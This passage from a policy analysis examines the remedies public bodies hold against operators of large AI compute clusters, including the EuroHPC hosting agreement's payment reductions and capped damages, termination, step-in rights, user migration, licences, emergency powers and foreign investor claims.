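The draft hosting agreement is a useful guide to ordinary remedies because it sets out each step. The EU pays up to 35% of a supercomputer's cost and owns it jointly with the participating states. The host, GRNET, is a Greek public technology body that runs the machine on their behalf. A private consortium with lenders and commercial customers would probably resist these remedies more than a public host would.

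EuroHPC JU has strong rights to information under this agreement. The host must keep auditable records of how users consume computing time and, on request, must set up an audit procedure covering user identities and access. The host stores the audit data online for at least 90 days and offline for as long as the agreement lasts. The Commission, the EU's anti-fraud office and its Court of Auditors can also carry out checks.

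If EuroHPC JU finds a breach, it can reduce its payments through the following procedure:

1. It sends a formal notice, and the host has ten days to respond.
2. If the host doesn't respond, it sends a reminder that specifies the measures it intends to take. The host has another ten days.
3. It announces the amount of the reduction and the reasons, and the host has ten days to comment.
4. It reduces the payment, or recovers money already paid, in proportion to the seriousness of the breach.

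This takes at least thirty days even if the host never replies. It could take much longer if the host answers every letter with a new plan, because the agreement calls for both sides to seek an amicable solution and sets no deadline for reaching one. The 12-day training run would be over before the deadline in the second letter. None of the agreement's remedies for breach lets EuroHPC JU order an immediate stop.

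EuroHPC JU can also claim agreed damages for significant or persistent breaches of a time limit, without having to prove its exact loss. For each hour of delay, the host owes 20% of the cost of a computing hour. If an hour of the whole machine cost €2,000, the host would owe €400 per hour of delay and reach the annual limit of €1 million after 2,500 hours, or about fifteen weeks. The host has thirty days to object before the claim becomes enforceable.

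That limit would be trivial for a gigafactory. A cluster that costs €2 billion and loses its value evenly over five years loses about €1.1 million a day, so a year's maximum damages would not cover one day of depreciation. An operator could treat the damages as a business expense if a forbidden customer paid well.

The agreement also limits the host's total liability to the remaining value of the supercomputer. The limit does not apply if the host causes the loss through gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, so it should not protect an operator that knowingly admits a forbidden customer. EuroHPC JU would still have to show how much it had lost, which is much easier to calculate for missing processor-hours than for a dangerous model that somebody has copied.

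Under a further clause, the host is not in breach when a user misuses the supercomputer, although it must report the incident and restore normal service. EuroHPC JU could still argue that the host had failed in its separate duty to prevent unauthorised use "by all reasonable means". But if the host checked the user's identity properly and the user lied, EuroHPC JU would have no claim against the host. A contract for a commercial cluster should therefore specify which checks the operator must make and how quickly it must suspend a suspicious job, so that the operator is in breach if it fails to do either.

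The agreement's eleven performance targets also don't measure whether users keep to the conditions on use, so a host could meet every target while a user trained a prohibited model on the machine. The targets include 97% availability after the first three months, no more than seven days of unscheduled outages a year, and a user satisfaction score above 3 out of 5.

EuroHPC JU has since replaced this text for its newer AI machines. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) approved new model agreements and required the Board's prior approval for any deviation, so an individual host cannot negotiate weaker remedies unless the Board agrees.

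### Termination with and without ownership

Under the 2023 agreement, EuroHPC JU can terminate if the host does not remedy a serious breach within sixty days. It does not have to wait if the breach clearly cannot be remedied, which would be true of a completed training run. It can also terminate if a change in the host's ownership is likely to substantially harm the host's performance.

Termination normally takes effect only when the supercomputer has left the host's building. The host must help transfer it to a new host with as little interruption as possible, and must pay the direct losses that the termination causes, including the cost of selecting the replacement. The new site needs at least 150 square metres of floor that can bear 2,200 kilograms per square metre, along with enough power and cooling. Finding such a site is feasible for one mid-range machine, but it would be much harder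 to find a vacant building for a full-size gigafactory, which needs at least 120 megawatts.

No consortium has signed a gigafactory framework contract yet. The table compares the older agreement with the main terms in the regulation, the tender and the preliminary slides that EuroHPC JU presented in June 2026.

| | 2023 hosting agreement | 2026 gigafactory contract |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | EuroHPC JU and participating states | The consortium |
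| Public payments | A share of the purchase price and running costs | Quarterly, for services already delivered |
| Liability | Remaining value of the machine, with exceptions | For the contract to settle |
| Change of owner | Possible termination if performance suffers | Prior approval, and possible termination if an ineligible country gains control |
| Effect of termination | The machine can move to another host | The public side stops buying access time |
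| Forum for disputes | General Court, then the Court of Justice | The same |

The EU can withhold money more easily if it pays after delivery. But the consortium could deliver every hour the EU ordered while also serving a forbidden customer elsewhere in the cluster, and then argue that the EU owes the full price. The contract would need to allow deductions for breaches of the usage conditions as well as for poor service.

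Ending a contract is a much weaker remedy for a public body that is not an owner. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* calls the EU "a minority tenant" in the gigafactories and argues that this reduces its influence. The EU could end its own contract, but it could not remove the owner or the other customers. A customer that the contract had forbidden could keep computing and might even rent the hours that the EU had given up.

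The ground for termination after a change of ownership is also narrow. The tender's list of eligible countries includes the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, so a buyer from one of them could take over an ordinary member of the consortium without giving grounds for termination. The coordinator, however, must remain under European control throughout the contract.

### What an 18-month dispute costs

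Under both contracts, disputes the parties cannot settle go to the EU's General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice. A judge can issue an urgent order before the full hearing, but only to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely regard a purely financial loss as irreparable. A public body might therefore get an urgent order to stop processors being moved to another continent, but probably not one to restore 10% of a cluster's hours.

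Suppose the dispute lasts 18 months. A €2 billion cluster that depreciates evenly over five years loses €400 million a year, or €600 million before the judgment. The loss is the same whenever the dispute begins, but the later it begins, the larger the loss is as a share of the cluster's remaining value.

| Dispute begins | Value at the start | Value at judgment | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cluster opens | €2.0 billion | €1.4 billion | 30% |
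| After one year | €1.6 billion | €1.0 billion | 38% |
| After two years | €1.2 billion | €0.6 billion | 50% |
| After three years | €0.8 billion | €0.2 billion | 75% |

If the machines keep working during the dispute, this loss comes from ordinary aging, but the dispute determines who benefits from their best years. An operator that rents out the public body's share in the meantime earns from nearly new processors, which are old by the time the public body wins its case.

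Delay therefore weakens every remedy meant to obtain the machines or their output, including termination followed by a move, step-in, and an order to restore access time. If the contract caps liability at the remaining value, as the hosting agreement does, the maximum claim shrinks as well. That agreement does not specify whether to measure the value at the time of the breach or of the judgment, and in this example the difference is €600 million. A claim for a fixed sum with interest keeps its value much better, provided the operator can still pay.

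Repayment of a subsidy is such a claim. A grant contract can require the operator to return the money after a serious breach, as Intel's still does. In the EU, the Commission can also order a government to recover misused aid from a company, with interest, even if the government would rather not. But the gigafactory contract leaves little to recover, because public bodies pay for services only after they are delivered. South Korea's original put option offered a stronger claim, but no company bid on those terms.

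Public bodies can shorten disputes by agreeing on a faster procedure at the start. In British construction contracts, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The parties must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final one. The same €2 billion cluster loses about €31 million in 28 days, roughly a twentieth of what it loses in 18 months.

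The contract can also set compensation in computing time instead of money. The hosting agreement mentions a small version of this, in which the host gives users extra access time equal to the processing hours they lost. Equal hours are not enough in a long dispute. A research group denied a million hours on new processors in 2029 would still be worse off if it received a million hours on the same processors in 2032, when its competitors had much faster ones. The operator should have to provide more hours the later it provides them.

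### Taking over the machines

A step-in right seems the best remedy against an uncooperative operator because the cluster keeps running under new management, but it requires people who can run the cluster, and they are hard to find at short notice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the main training run, on about 16,000 processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers who know the system can automate most of the recovery, but a ministry that took over without them would see the job stop on the first morning.

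The tender gives an idea of what a new team would have to take over: the hardware, cloud software, job scheduling, data handling, maintenance, disaster recovery and control of administrators' accounts. Qualified staff of the host or the coordinator must perform the critical tasks within the EU. This keeps the work under European law but leaves the knowledge with the companies the public side might need to replace.

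South Korea has the same problem with the processors it bought itself because, as Kim notes, the cloud companies' engineers are the ones who gain experience with new hardware. To replace one of these companies, the ministry would have to move the processors or ask another company in the programme to take over.

Paying to run the site is a further obstacle. At a hypothetical €80 per megawatt-hour, a 120-megawatt gigafactory would use about €7 million of electricity a month. The public body would also have to pay staff and suppliers, and commercial customers would expect it to honour their contracts. If it could not, they would leave and it would lose their revenue. Lenders often have a step-in right of their own and may insist on using it first.

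A public body can prepare for this by naming a substitute operator before the cluster opens. In Europe, the supercomputing centres that already host EuroHPC's machines are the obvious candidates, since the regulation allows one of them to coordinate a gigafactory. The substitute's engineers would need up-to-date copies of the system's settings, emergency administrator accounts and permission to use the licensed software. They should also practise, for example by running part of the cluster for a weekend each year. The hosting agreement requires less than this. It obliges the host to hand over information after termination, but provides only that the parties "may agree" on a transition plan, when they are unlikely to agree.

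### Moving users elsewhere

Even a good substitute may fail, so users need to be able to leave. A university in the middle of a training run must take its data, its code and the latest saved version of its model with it. If all three work on another operator's machines, the university loses a few days. But if the code depends on the first operator's database and scheduling tools, the university's programmers may have to rewrite it before the run can resume, which gives the university a reason to oppose any remedy that closes the cluster.

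The hosting agreement makes users responsible for their own backups and generally frees the host from liability for lost data. The host must keep backups for at least a month, but users who rely only on those backups would need the operator's cooperation while the public body was in dispute with it.

Copying the data also takes time. The agreement requires a network connection of at least 100 gigabits per second, which can carry a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in about 22 hours at full speed. If the users together stored 50 petabytes and all left at once, the transfer would take more than six weeks. A public body should keep copies of its most important data elsewhere from the start.

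Finished AI services, which will make up a large part of the public access time at the gigafactories, are the hardest to move. A hospital that sends its scans to a model owned by the operator cannot take that model to another supplier. If the model were openly available, or the hospital had a licence to run a copy elsewhere, a new supplier could restore much the same service. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers rights to switch providers and export their data, but it does not require an operator to hand over its own model.

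### Licences and emergency powers

A regulator can act against an operator without a contract, as Norway can with an oil company and the United States can with a buyer of American chips. It can withdraw a licence quickly if the law allows immediate suspension, but only for reasons related to the licence's purpose. A city, for example, could not normally revoke a data centre's water permit on the grounds that a customer was training a dangerous model. The state can withdraw a licence on those grounds only if the licence covers how the cluster is used.

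Emergency powers are broader and faster, and their side effects are harder to predict. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods against Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The order let the minister block company decisions such as moving assets abroad. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries faced shortages of basic chips. The minister suspended the order in November.

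A government that seized a compute cluster could face similar retaliation from whoever supplies the cluster's processors, software or spare parts. It would also need the same engineers as a step-in. For a single dangerous run, it would be safer to order the operator to pause that job, preserve the records and keep all other customers' jobs running. The operator could do this within minutes if the law and its customer contracts already provided for it.

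### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign investors can make strong remedies expensive. Many investment treaties let an investor from one country take the other country's government to arbitration. The investor can claim compensation if the government takes its property without paying for it or treats it unfairly. Tribunals usually award money rather than order the government to reverse its decision, so a state can still act if it is willing to pay.

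The state's conduct as a shareholder can also lead to such a claim. In 2015 South Korea's National Pension Service voted its shares in favour of a merger between two Samsung companies, one of which, Samsung C&T, is now a member of the consortium building the national AI centre. The American fund Elliott, which had opposed the merger, argued that the government had improperly influenced the vote. In 2023 a tribunal ordered South Korea to pay about $54 million, plus interest and costs, and the government challenged the award in the English courts.

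Within the EU, this risk depends on where the investor comes from. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that such arbitration clauses in treaties between member states conflict with EU law. A Danish fund with a stake in a Spanish gigafactory would therefore have to use the ordinary courts. A fund from outside the EU might be able to go to arbitration if its country had a suitable treaty with Spain.

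Publishing conditions in advance is the state's best protection against investor claims. An investor that knew a change of owner needed approval when it bought into a gigafactory would struggle to argue that a refusal was unexpected, as long as the governance body followed its own rules and gave reasons. The investor would have a much stronger case if officials added a condition after it had invested. Treaties often also contain exceptions for essential security, but governments and tribunals disagree about how broadly they apply.

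### Remedies that hurt the public body itself

A public body may also hold back from enforcing its rights because it would be the first to suffer. If a health service uses the cluster to read its scans, the minister cannot credibly threaten to terminate the contract next month, and the operator knows this. In the Granite City dispute, the American government wanted the plant to keep working, so its threat served its interest. Most remedies against a compute operator harm the state's interest because they interrupt the service it has paid for.

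A public body is freer to act if only researchers use the cluster, because most research can wait a few weeks. If the cluster also runs essential services, the public body can limit the damage by aiming the remedy at the customer or job that caused the breach. It can also put hospitals and other essential users under a separate contract that stays in force if the main one ends, or pay an unrelated operator for spare capacity. If its essential services need 500 processors, 500 more at €2 an hour each would cost about €8.8 million a year, and the public body could use them for ordinary research until those services needed them.
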